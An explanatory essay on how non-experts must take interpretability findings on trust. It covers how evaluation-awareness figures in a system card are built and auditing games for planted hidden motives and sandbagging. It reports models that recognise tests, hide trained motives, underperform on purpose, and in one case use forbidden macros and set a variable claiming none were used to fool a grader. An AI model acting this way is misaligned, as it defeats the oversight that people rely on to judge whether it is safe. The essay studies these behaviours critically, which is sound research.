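# Interpretability Findings as Testimony: What Non-Experts Take on Trust and What Access Changes

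## Why most people meet interpretability findings as reports

Interpretability researchers study how a trained AI model works by examining the numbers inside it. An interpretability finding is a claim, based on this examination, about what a model represents, computes or intends. Researchers hope to learn things that a model's behaviour does not show, such as whether a model that behaves well in a safety test has recognised that it is being tested. Very few people will ever examine a model this way. Legislators, journalists and the public read about the findings afterwards, often in a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

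A typical system card might include a sentence like this invented one: "Using probes on the model's activations, we found no evidence that it recognised our safety tests as tests." Suppose a legislator reads this while deciding how to vote on an AI bill. She can check that the company published the sentence, look up the technical words, and perhaps ask the company who ran the analysis. But she cannot check whether the probes would have detected recognition if it had been there, or whether the team left out another analysis with worse results, so she has to rely on the company's word for both.

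### What researchers examine

A language model is a very large calculation whose behavior is determined by numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. When someone types a question, the model turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which uses its own weights to produce new lists. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with every input. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats the process. Only people who have the weights can recompute the activations for any input they choose.

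None of these numbers comes with a label. Four methods for attaching meaning to them recur in reports:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from activations, in the simplest case by multiplying each number by a learned coefficient, adding up the products and checking whether the total passes a threshold.
- Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or removing one, to see how the model's behaviour changes.
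- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many components, only a few of them active at a time, to which people or other models then give readable labels.
- An activation verbalizer is a second model that researchers train to describe the first model's activations in ordinary language.

Some interpretability techniques are simpler than they sound. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called simple, boring and effective. A good school pupil could do the arithmetic of a basic probe. Choosing examples that train it to detect the right concept is harder, as is knowing what else in those examples it might have learned to detect.

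### Competence and access

To check the finding, the legislator would need both access to the model and the skill to examine it. Philosophers described both barriers decades before language models existed. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, quotes a passage by Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on why laypeople cannot verify astronomy or chemistry for themselves. According to the passage, a layperson cannot get hold of an observatory and would not know how to use one. Laypeople who did make an observation that contradicted the textbook would be right to assume that they had made a mistake.

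The second half of that passage describes the competence barrier, which comes in degrees. Hardwig thought he could understand studies of how mass media affect voters but could not judge their quality. He could not even read the papers on relativity. Most readers of a system card are probably in the first position, able to follow a chart of probe scores but not to judge whether the test behind it was fair.

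There is no reliable count of the people who could judge an interpretability finding. A tally of staff at specialist organisations misses university researchers who do the same work under another name, and it includes employees who do something else. The best public indicator is workshop attendance. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a further meeting, that the field's workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, drew over 600 people. Some of them were curious visitors, and many working researchers will not have attended. That figure is consistent with a field of hundreds, perhaps the low thousands, but anything more exact would be a guess.

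The other barrier is access, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their flagship models. Customers get black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs. Only the developer and those it authorizes get white-box access, which extends to weights, activations and gradients (numbers showing how a small change in one quantity would alter another). In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) point out that the standard interface to a language model returns only the final text and discards the rest of the computation, which they call a design choice. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, but Mason and Anand think the industry is becoming more opaque.

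An obvious way round would be to ask the model. Mason and Anand tried a version of this on four families of models, asking each model how confident it was in its answers, some of them correct and some made up. They scored the replies by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen fabrication. Coin-tossing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so stated confidence tended to be higher for the fabrications. (A user who knew this could read the signal backwards, but would first have to establish that the pattern held for the model in front of her.)

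A measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens did better, at 0.757, while combinations of features taken from the text alone never passed 0.70. That gap is real but not large. Mason and Anand also offer a proof that no supervisor who sees only text can reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions, but it covers only cases where checking the answer takes more resources than the supervisor has. The experiment tested made-up facts and provides little evidence about what a model intends. Still, it is some evidence that the numbers withheld from users carry information that the text lacks.

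Some people face only one of the two barriers, lack of expertise and lack of access. A professor who has published on probes for years can judge whether the method in the system card is sensible. But if the weights are closed, she cannot run it and must take the company's word for the result, just as the legislator does. A journalist who downloads an openly published model has the weights but does not know how to analyze them. For a closed model, only the developer's own specialists and skilled outsiders whom the developer admits have both the expertise and the access.

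### Taking someone's word for it

Philosophers call a statement testimony when someone accepts it because another person or body asserts it. The term covers everyday statements such as weather forecasts, as well as statements made in court. Hardly anyone disputes that people can learn things this way. Gelfert (2018) writes in *Testimony* that most of the argument is over how and when they do.

Hardwig considers an expert A, a layperson B and a claim p. Only A has evidence for p, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig holds that this makes B's belief in p rational, even if B could not have done the research, cannot assess it and does not understand it. Otherwise, he argues, we would have to call most beliefs in any complex society irrational and say that people become less rational as their society learns more.

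Hardwig also insists that B's reasons are evidence that A knows what she is talking about, not evidence for p. The case for p gets no stronger when B hears about A's research, and a chain of people vouching for one another has to end with somebody who did the research. This is the most contested part of the account. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but rejects the thesis that they thereby believe without evidence. Almassi's description seems more natural for the legislator. If she knows that a company's earlier findings held up when outsiders tested them, it would be strange to say that she has no evidence for the next one. Hardwig's fallback is that B's reasons depend on A's, whatever one calls them. If the company's analysis was bad, the legislator's good reasons for trusting it don't make it any better.

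The word "blind" comes from a second Hardwig paper, published in 1991. Goldman (2001) notes in *Experts* that Hardwig first wrote there that trust must be "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualifier. Kappel (2014) explains in *Believing on Trust* that trust is blind in the sense that the reasons supporting what a person knows may include some that she does not have herself and knows only that others have. Goldman thinks the word "blind" concedes too much, because if reliance on an expert really is blind, it is hard to see how it could be rationally justified, and this brings back a scepticism that Hardwig meant to avoid.

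Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was arrived at. Kappel observes that usually nobody in such a project can confirm that every colleague did their part properly. He suggests treating trust as a disposition to believe a source without first inferring that it is reliable. In his view, this disposition can support knowledge as long as it discriminates between sources and gives way when there are warning signs. People inside an AI company presumably rely on each other in a similar way, since those who write the system card may not be those who trained the probe.

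Hardwig allows one large exception to deference. A layperson may reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. He adds that these suspicions matter less to the expert's peers, who can test the argument and will discover the bias. Closed weights weaken this check, because if no outside researcher can rerun the analysis, peers also have to worry about the company's motives.

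Tyler Burge (1993) and Richard Foley (1994) think a hearer needs very little before believing a speaker. Burge's principle, which Goldman quotes, is that a person may accept what someone presents as true if it is intelligible to him and he has no stronger reason against it. Foley thinks it is reasonable to be influenced by other people's opinions without any special information that they are reliable. Reductionists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony.

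Both sides face awkward cases. Burge and Foley seem to permit believing an anonymous blogger whom the reader has no grounds to doubt. Reductionists have trouble accounting for small children, who learn from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable, and for the traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel.

Interpretability findings pose a particular problem for the reductionist. The legislator's reasons for trusting a company's probes will be things like earlier reports, the opinion of an academic adviser, or a news story about an audit. Nearly all of that is more testimony, so a strict reductionist might have to say that she is not justified in believing the sentence. On the Burge and Foley view, she can begin by believing it, but only barely, because the company has a commercial interest in the answer, and that kind of consideration can cancel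 a default entitlement. The sentence may also not be intelligible to her in Burge's sense if she takes "found no evidence" to mean that the company showed there was nothing to find.

Goldman sidesteps the dispute by arguing that, whatever the default is, what a hearer learns about the speaker can overturn it. He imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to a bystander describe the make and colour of passing traffic. Believing the descriptions seems reasonable until the listener opens his eyes and sees that the bystander is wearing a blindfold. Default rules also fail when speakers contradict each other, since nobody can be entitled to believe both. This leads to what Goldman calls the novice/expert problem, which is whether someone without expertise can justifiably decide which putative expert to believe while remaining a novice. She cannot use her own opinions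 on the subject to decide.

Goldman goes on to look for evidence that novices could use to judge experts. Some people hope that interpretability will let them avoid this problem with AI, but novices may just have a new set of experts to judge.

### Who reports, and what they can see

The blindfold has a direct counterpart here, which is whether the person making the claim could examine the model's internals. That depends partly on who is speaking:

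- Developers, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, report on models that they built and want people to use.
- Auditors, such as Apollo Research and METR, report on other organisations' models, with whatever access they can get.
- Tool-builders, such as Decode Research, make the software and labelled components that other people use in their analyses.

These groups overlap more than the list suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from all five of the organisations just named.

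Three arrangements let someone other than the developer look inside a model, or at least hear from someone who has:

- With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and examine the model.
- Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets chosen outsiders run defined operations on the model, such as reading its activations on inputs that they supply.
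- In a third-party audit, an outside body examines the model and reports its own conclusions, sometimes through an embedded evaluator who works inside the company with access close to an employee's.

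## How a measurement inside a model becomes a claim in a report

In 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of outside users access to its model Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card for it. One of the card's key findings is that the model "privately considers the possibility that it's being tested" in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural test suite. A safety test is supposed to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, but a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would still pass. Nobody could have got the 29% figure by reading the transcripts, because in most of these cases the model's text shows no suspicion.

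Anthropic calls evaluation awareness "verbalized" when the model's answer or written reasoning mentions a test. It calls awareness "latent" when white-box methods suggest that the model thinks it is in a test, and "unverbalized" when they suggest this but the text does not mention it. Latent awareness is therefore defined by what these methods detect, so a finding of it can be no more reliable than they are.

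The transcripts come from automated audits, in which one AI model sets up a situation and plays the user while the model under test responds. In one, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for a darknet marketplace and declined the user's request to buy weapons-grade uranium. Before measuring anything, Anthropic had a language model remove transcripts whose scenario or instructions mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Without that filter, a tool could have seemed to work by picking up a fact stated in the prompt. The percentages describe only the remaining transcripts, and the account of the analysis does not give their number.

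### Building the probe

One of the two instruments was a probe. To make it, Anthropic's researchers generated two groups of prompts. Those in the first group announce a test, with phrases such as "this is a test". Those in the second describe the same situation without the announcement. The model processes every prompt, and the researchers record its activations at a chosen layer and token, which gives a list of numbers h for each prompt. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

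v = (1/n₁) Σ h(test prompts) − (1/n₀) Σ h(matched prompts)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of prompts in the two groups. The entries of v usually serve as the probe's coefficients, so a new activation gets the score:

s(h) = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) on the test prompts and (1, 1) on the others. Then v is (2, 0), and a new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5. The point halfway between the two averages scores 4, so a researcher who set the threshold there would count the new activation as a sign of test awareness. Its second entry is far from any value seen on the prompts, but it doesn't affect the score because both groups had the same average for that entry.

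The subtraction removes what the groups share and leaves all their differences, including unintended ones. What the probe measures therefore depends on the choice of prompts. If the main difference is an explicit announcement, the probe may respond to announcements and miss any suspicion that an implausible scenario could arouse. Anthropic's description of the probe quotes the one phrase but no full prompts, and it does not name the layer or the token.

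The next choice is the threshold. Anthropic used the probe to pick out transcripts among the top 5% of scores. A cut-off like that flags 5% of any collection, including one with no awareness in it at all, so it can tell researchers which transcripts to read first but cannot tell anyone how common awareness is. (When it monitored training, the company compared scores with a separate calibration set, and there the share of flagged transcripts can rise and fall.)

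Anthropic found the probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the other instrument, an activation verbalizer. It therefore used the probe as a cross-check, and the four examples in the card are transcripts that both instruments flagged. Such examples could occur even if the instruments were unrelated, since about one in twenty of the verbalizer's hits would land in the probe's top 5% by chance. The actual proportion would be informative, but the card's discussion gives only the examples.

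### Turning activations into words

The published percentages come from the verbalizer, which Anthropic applied to the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant". That colon marks the start of the model's turn, and the model often stores information about its upcoming reply there. In the uranium case, the verbalizer's output included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Anthropic then graded each output for signs that the model took the situation for a test.

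When the card came out, readers could not look up how the company had trained the verbalizer. The method appeared on 7 May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a system that pairs the verbalizer with another language model, the reconstructor, which receives only the verbalizer's text and tries to rebuild the activation h from it. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

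1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The symbol h̄ stands for the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained the pair on summaries of ordinary text, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

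That score does not directly reward the verbalizer for accuracy. A text can contain the information the reconstructor needs and still include false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such details when they compared the texts with the model's input, though the general theme was right more often than the specifics. They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code in which words did not have their ordinary meanings. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

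A harder problem is that the verbalizer is a capable language model and could add its own inferences. Suppose an activation encodes only that the text is a coding problem in a familiar benchmark format. The verbalizer might infer the problem's purpose from that format and write "evaluation", even if the model under study had made no such inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but speculate that it is less likely than if they asked a model about the whole conversation, because the verbalizer receives only one activation at a time.

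Because nobody can observe what a model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the readings indirectly on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. They compared test transcripts with real use, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from test awareness. The readings moved in the expected direction each time, though several of the differences from rewriting prompts were within noise. The exception was a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, where the verbalizer found less awareness than the model had openly stated. This was partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from very long responses, but the verbalizer's output did not mention the model's suspicion even for tokens next to where the model stated it. They conclude that the method is good for comparing conditions, but that a reading of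 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In a separate experiment on a model with an implanted hidden motive, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms for that motive. Autoencoders trained on layers two-thirds of the way through did not, although their texts often mentioned specific biases the motive had caused.

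### Steering to test for an effect

Reading an activation accurately does not show that the model's behaviour depends on it. To test whether it does, Anthropic ran a steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview. Researchers built three vectors by subtraction, as for the probe. The first contrasted prompts in which an agent recognises a test with prompts in which it does not. The second contrasted prompts in which someone is monitoring the outputs with prompts in which no one is. The third used prompts about an agent that behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. The researchers then reran the audits while subtracting a small multiple of a vector from the activations at all layers.

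Anthropic also chose the size of that multiple. It used 0.1, on a scale where 1.0 matches the average size of activations in the middle layer, because this was roughly the largest value that didn't make the model produce strange output. For comparison, the researchers also steered with vectors that should have nothing to do with testing, such as one for the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. If those had changed the model's behaviour as much, the content of the test vectors would not have mattered.

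Suppressing the test-related vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Most of the increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception and cooperation with harmful system prompts increased less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic adds that the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. In one passage, Anthropic attributes a moderate increase to all three vectors, but in another it describes some of their effects as modest or nonsignificant.

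This is decent evidence that something in those vectors restrains the model, but weaker evidence that it is a belief about being tested. A prompt about monitoring and a prompt from a would-be criminal may both activate a general wariness, and a model with less wariness would presumably help more people do harmful things. That would fit the results, with misuse at the top. The train vectors cannot rule out this explanation because they are unrelated to wariness as well as to testing. A better control would be a vector for suspicion of the user in a situation that is plainly real.

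### Writing the sentence

The 29% in the summary depends on all the earlier choices and on what is counted, and the same audits could also have given a headline of 8% or "most". Anthropic reports that 83.0% of turns in the filtered audits showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness in some form. A single investigation can contain several conversations that the model sees as separate, and 71.3% of those conversations showed no unverbalized awareness. The remaining 28.7% is evidently the summary's 29%. Most whole investigations contained some latent awareness, though Anthropic suspects that this is partly due to later "debrief" conversations that discuss evaluation openly.

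The figures lost more context when others repeated them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post that argues for giving outside evaluators the same access as a company's own evaluators, cites 6.5% unverbalized awareness and 0.8% verbalized awareness for Mythos Preview without saying what these are percentages of. They add up to 7.3%, close to the 7.6%, so they are almost certainly shares of turns from the breakdown of that figure. Turns in which the model both mentioned a test and triggered the verbalizer may account for the remaining 0.3 points.

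Apollo Research also says that autoencoder readings show signs of awareness "16% of the time". That number appears in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, and refers to a single test of whether the model, Opus 4.6, takes destructive actions while writing code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the reading of any one token showed awareness, a rule they call arbitrary. If the 50 readings were independent, a rate of about 0.35% per reading would be enough for 16% of transcripts to count as aware. Readers can't conclude anything from comparing 6.5% with 16%.

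| Figure | What it is a share of | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | Separate conversations in the audits | Mythos Preview |
| 7.6% | Turns in the audits, verbalized or not | Mythos Preview |
| 6.5% and 0.8% | Probably the same turns, unverbalized and verbalized | Mythos Preview |
| About 0.3% | Turns in 465 internal coding transcripts (a control) | Mythos Preview |
| 16% | Transcripts of a destructive-coding test with a hit in any of 50 tokens | Opus 4.6 |
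| 26% | Problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by the same rule | Opus 4.6 |
| Under 1% | Real conversations whose users had allowed their use for training | Opus 4.6 |

Anthropic says the 29% is low enough that, together with its other evidence, it has a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual situations. The reasoning is presumably that a model that misbehaves when it feels unobserved would have done so in the other 71% of conversations. This holds only if the verbalizer rarely misses awareness and the unaware conversations cover the dangerous situations. The card gives some reason to doubt the second condition, because unverbalized awareness was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes autonomy and the discovery of wrongdoing, where an unguarded reaction would be most worth seeing. However, Anthropic found no obvious difference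 between the model's alignment scores in those scenarios and its scores elsewhere.

How often a model recognises a test also doesn't show how much that recognition changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in ordinary ones. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and 25% of ordinary cases, a differential of −20 percentage points, so it appears to meet a 10% safety limit that it exceeds in ordinary use. A model could recognise every test and still have a differential of zero, or recognise few tests and have a large differential if those few were the tests of scheming.

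### Three strengths of claim

A phrase like "privately considers" can mean that a concept can be decoded from the activations, that the model uses the concept, or that the concept explains what the model did. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

To show that a concept can be decoded, researchers need correct readings on new examples and controls showing that the readings don't just reflect words in the prompt. The main control for Mythos Preview was a set of 465 internal coding transcripts with about 2,700 turns, of which only seven showed latent awareness of being tested. That is a low rate of apparent false alarms, but Anthropic warns that it could be higher in real conversations where the stakes resemble those of the audits. The evidence makes it likely that the activations contain information about testing and that the verbalizer finds some of it.

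To support a claim that the model uses the concept, researchers have to intervene on the representation and see the behaviour change by more than it does under a comparable but irrelevant intervention. The steering test provides this evidence for the three vectors. No one intervened on the turns that the verbalizer had flagged, so its readings lack this evidence.

An explanation has to account for the behaviour better than its rivals do. Mythos Preview may have represented a request to buy uranium as a test when it refused, but it would probably have refused anyway. Researchers could check by suppressing test awareness in that conversation and seeing whether the model still refuses, but the card reports no such result for its four examples. Apollo Research reports work with OpenAI on the model o3 that comes closer to an explanation. Removing test-aware passages from the model's written reasoning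 raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. So the test awareness in o3's written reasoning accounted for part of its good behaviour on average. Testing the effect of unwritten awareness would need a separate experiment.

These differences can blur when the audience changes. The card describes a training task in which Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used them anyway, and then defined a variable called No_macro_used and set it to true. The verbalizer's output mentioned an attempt to fool a grader. Anthropic says in the card that it did not test whether this latent reasoning affected what the model wrote. In its post for general readers, Anthropic describes what appears to be the same case and writes that the method "revealed" the model thinking about how to avoid detection. A reader of the post could easily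 take this as an explanation of why the model cheated.

### When words about a state count as evidence for it

The verbalizer makes statements about a model's inner state, and so does a model that says it suspects a test. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asks when a machine's statement about itself is evidence that the statement is true. She requires that the statement be about the machine that produces it and that it be connected to the state it reports, just as rain is part of why a truthful speaker says it is raining. She examined claims about consciousness made by models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that trained statements shifted with the framing of the question and did not depend on any identifiable state. A trained denial of consciousness was therefore no better evidence than a trained affirmation.

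To check the second condition, a researcher has to identify the state by some means other than the report it is supposed to explain, then alter the state while keeping the prompt fixed. If the prompt changes too, a change in the answer may come from the new wording.

Most of the checks on the verbalizer fall short of this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, or made test prompts more realistic, they changed the prompt. Their steering experiment comes much closer. They kept the prompts the same and derived the vectors from contrasting prompts, without using the verbalizer. On all six evaluations, the readings rose when they added the vectors and fell when they subtracted them. The remaining weakness is that steering also changes what the model writes, and the readings came from tokens in its responses, so the verbalizer may have been reacting partly to different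 text.

The model's own remarks about tests also pass in part, since suppressing the vectors made Mythos Preview mention tests less often. But subtracting a direction built from prompts about tests might just make the model less likely to produce words like "test". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar worry about one of their experiments and designed another to avoid it. A user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and the model nearly always gives an even number. The researchers took the verbalizer's text, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference at a single token. This produced odd answers much more often than adding a random vector did, which is hard to explain as just making a particular word more likely. However, the direction came from the verbalizer's own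 text, so the researchers had not identified the state independently, and they could not reproduce the set-up through the public interface.

### AI systems among the readers

People did little of the reading behind the 29%. An AI model conducted the audits, another filtered the transcripts, and the verbalizer that described the activations was a retrained earlier version of Mythos Preview. In the published method, the verbalizer is first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

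In the Opus 4.6 study, a language model then decided whether each description amounted to test awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it on 97% of them. This shows that the grader classified the descriptions much as a person would, but the researchers could not check the descriptions against the beliefs of the model being studied. Anthropic drew welfare scores from its main audits of Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview was one of the two models that conducted and scored those investigations.

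Hardwig's chain of people vouching for one another had to end with somebody who did the research. Anthropic's researchers did do research, in that they designed the tests, chose the controls and read many transcripts. But they often had only a machine's description of what a particular activation meant, and they had to decide how far to believe it. In one case in the card, Mythos Preview deleted a test file, and the verbalizer's output referred to a grader on roughly a tenth of the tokens. A sparse autoencoder, used as a second instrument, showed signs of knowing rule-breaking but nothing specifically about a grader. The researchers were inclined to trust the verbalizer because its readings were so persistent, and they suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the concept.

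## How often interpretability methods give the right answer

When Anthropic's two instruments disagreed about Mythos Preview, nobody could check either one against what the model had actually been thinking. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden motive or habit, giving the model to investigators who don't know what was hidden, and measuring how often they find it. That proportion estimates the sensitivity of the investigators' method, the probability that it finds a property that is present. Readers also need to know how often a method reports a property that is absent, but fewer tests measure that.

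### Looking for a planted motive

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that it did so. They then ran an auditing game, in which teams who hadn't been told the model's objective tried to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to establish a success rate. If each counts as an independent trial, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

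Anthropic later had AI auditors play the same game. The target, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, puts chocolate in every recipe, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions, and the auditor wins by naming the one motive behind all of this. Auditors had won with earlier interpretability tools, which helped them trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. In a real case, such data might be extremely rare or absent. Without the data, auditors with an activation verbalizer named the motive 12% to 15% of the time, while auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

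The verbalizer improved the auditors' odds at least fourfold, but they still failed in more than five out of six games. A company that ran this audit once and found nothing would have learned very little, because the audit would most likely find nothing even if the motive were there.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models instead of one. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism towards AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. They planted each behaviour in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, training some on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then taught each model not to confess, either by training it to imitate evasive answers or by using a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

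The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and use one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses. The scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

With chat alone the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not look inside the model at all. In each, an auxiliary model wrote a large and varied batch of inputs and the target responded to every one. Having the target continue raw text brought success to 58.0%, having it write the user's side of a conversation reached 53.2%, and forcing it to begin its answer with chosen words reached 51.6%. Without the auxiliary model, these techniques did no better than chat. White-box tools helped on only one of the four types of target:

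| How the researchers planted and hid the behaviour | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|
| Documents, then imitation of evasive answers | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations, then imitation of evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents, then KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations, then KTO | Down 3.8 points |

These averages cover five tools whose results differed. One tool, which steered the target towards honesty, lowered success by 11 points on the first type of model, so the other four must have raised it by about 11 points on average. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued.

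Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, with one notable exception. On one of the models with the anti-regulation habit, chat alone revealed the habit in 1 of 16 runs, and a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. But an activation oracle (a verbalizer that answers questions about activations) reached 14, and two of the black-box tools reached 15.

Looking inside a model may still be useful despite these results. The outputs of three of the white-box tools came from 50 fixed, generic prompts, so a habit that appears only in particular conversations might have left few traces in them. The investigator also failed to use good evidence. On a model that cheats at coding tests, the autoencoder identified components for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might learn more from the same outputs.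 The label "black-box" was also loose, since all three winning techniques need control over how the input is formatted, which an ordinary chat window does not give.

### When some of the models are innocent

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so investigators could safely assume there was one to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that included harmless models. Sandbagging means concealing a capability during tests, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three were harmless, though the red team could give them unusual behaviors to confuse the investigators.

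A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, one fewer than it would have by calling every model innocent.

Even so, Taylor and colleagues thought the probes more promising than the black-box methods, because they correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests. But the innocent models' odd habits also triggered the probes, and the blue team struggled to decide which scores to treat as suspicious. The researchers say that ten models, including those from a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates. The game does show that skilled people with white-box access can work for weeks and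 still be confidently wrong about most of the models they examine.

White-box methods did better on the sandbagging models than in AuditBench, probably because the hidden behaviours were different. Many of the AuditBench behaviours appear in the model's output if someone finds the right prompt, whereas the sandbagging models' answers contained very little evidence of sandbagging. Outsiders most need interpretability findings in cases like the sandbagging one, where they are also least able to check them.

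### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Of the four methods that recur in reports, sparse autoencoders have the most evidence against them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, particularly prompts unlike those in the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than the simplest kind of probe. The team concluded that probes needed few resources and worked very well, and it made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

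Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Probes built on sparse autoencoders sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. The autoencoders also seemed good at exposing mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but the researchers later got similar results without them. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. A reader who sees an impressive score therefore has reason to ask what a simpler method would have scored.

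All of this concerns usefulness. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the components are real, using artificial activations whose make-up they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions f in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here bᵢ is 1 if direction i is on and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ sets its strength. On average, 20 directions are on at once. An autoencoder that works as intended should recover the 3,200 directions from the activations alone.

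In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were the most common ones. That is worrying for safety work, since a concept such as deceiving a grader may be active only rarely. The fourth design recovered 99.9% when all directions were equally common, so the choice of design matters a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use variance explained to evaluate their verbalizer, although results for autoencoders do not carry over to it directly.

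Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some parts at or near random values. The partly random versions did about as well. When another model used each component's label to predict which passages would activate it, accuracy was 0.87 for the partly random versions and 0.90 for the ordinary ones. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for picking out a concept such as sentiment, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing a fact without disturbing others. These results suggest that a clear label that predicts activation well is weak evidence that training has found something the model uses.

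Most of the close matches, though, came from a version whose directions were only partly random, because training could move them until their cosine similarity to the starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a part of length 0.6 that training was free to choose. With the directions fully frozen, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score fell from over 0.7 to around 0.6 in another. So training does add something, but the usual tests measure it poorly. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the technique.

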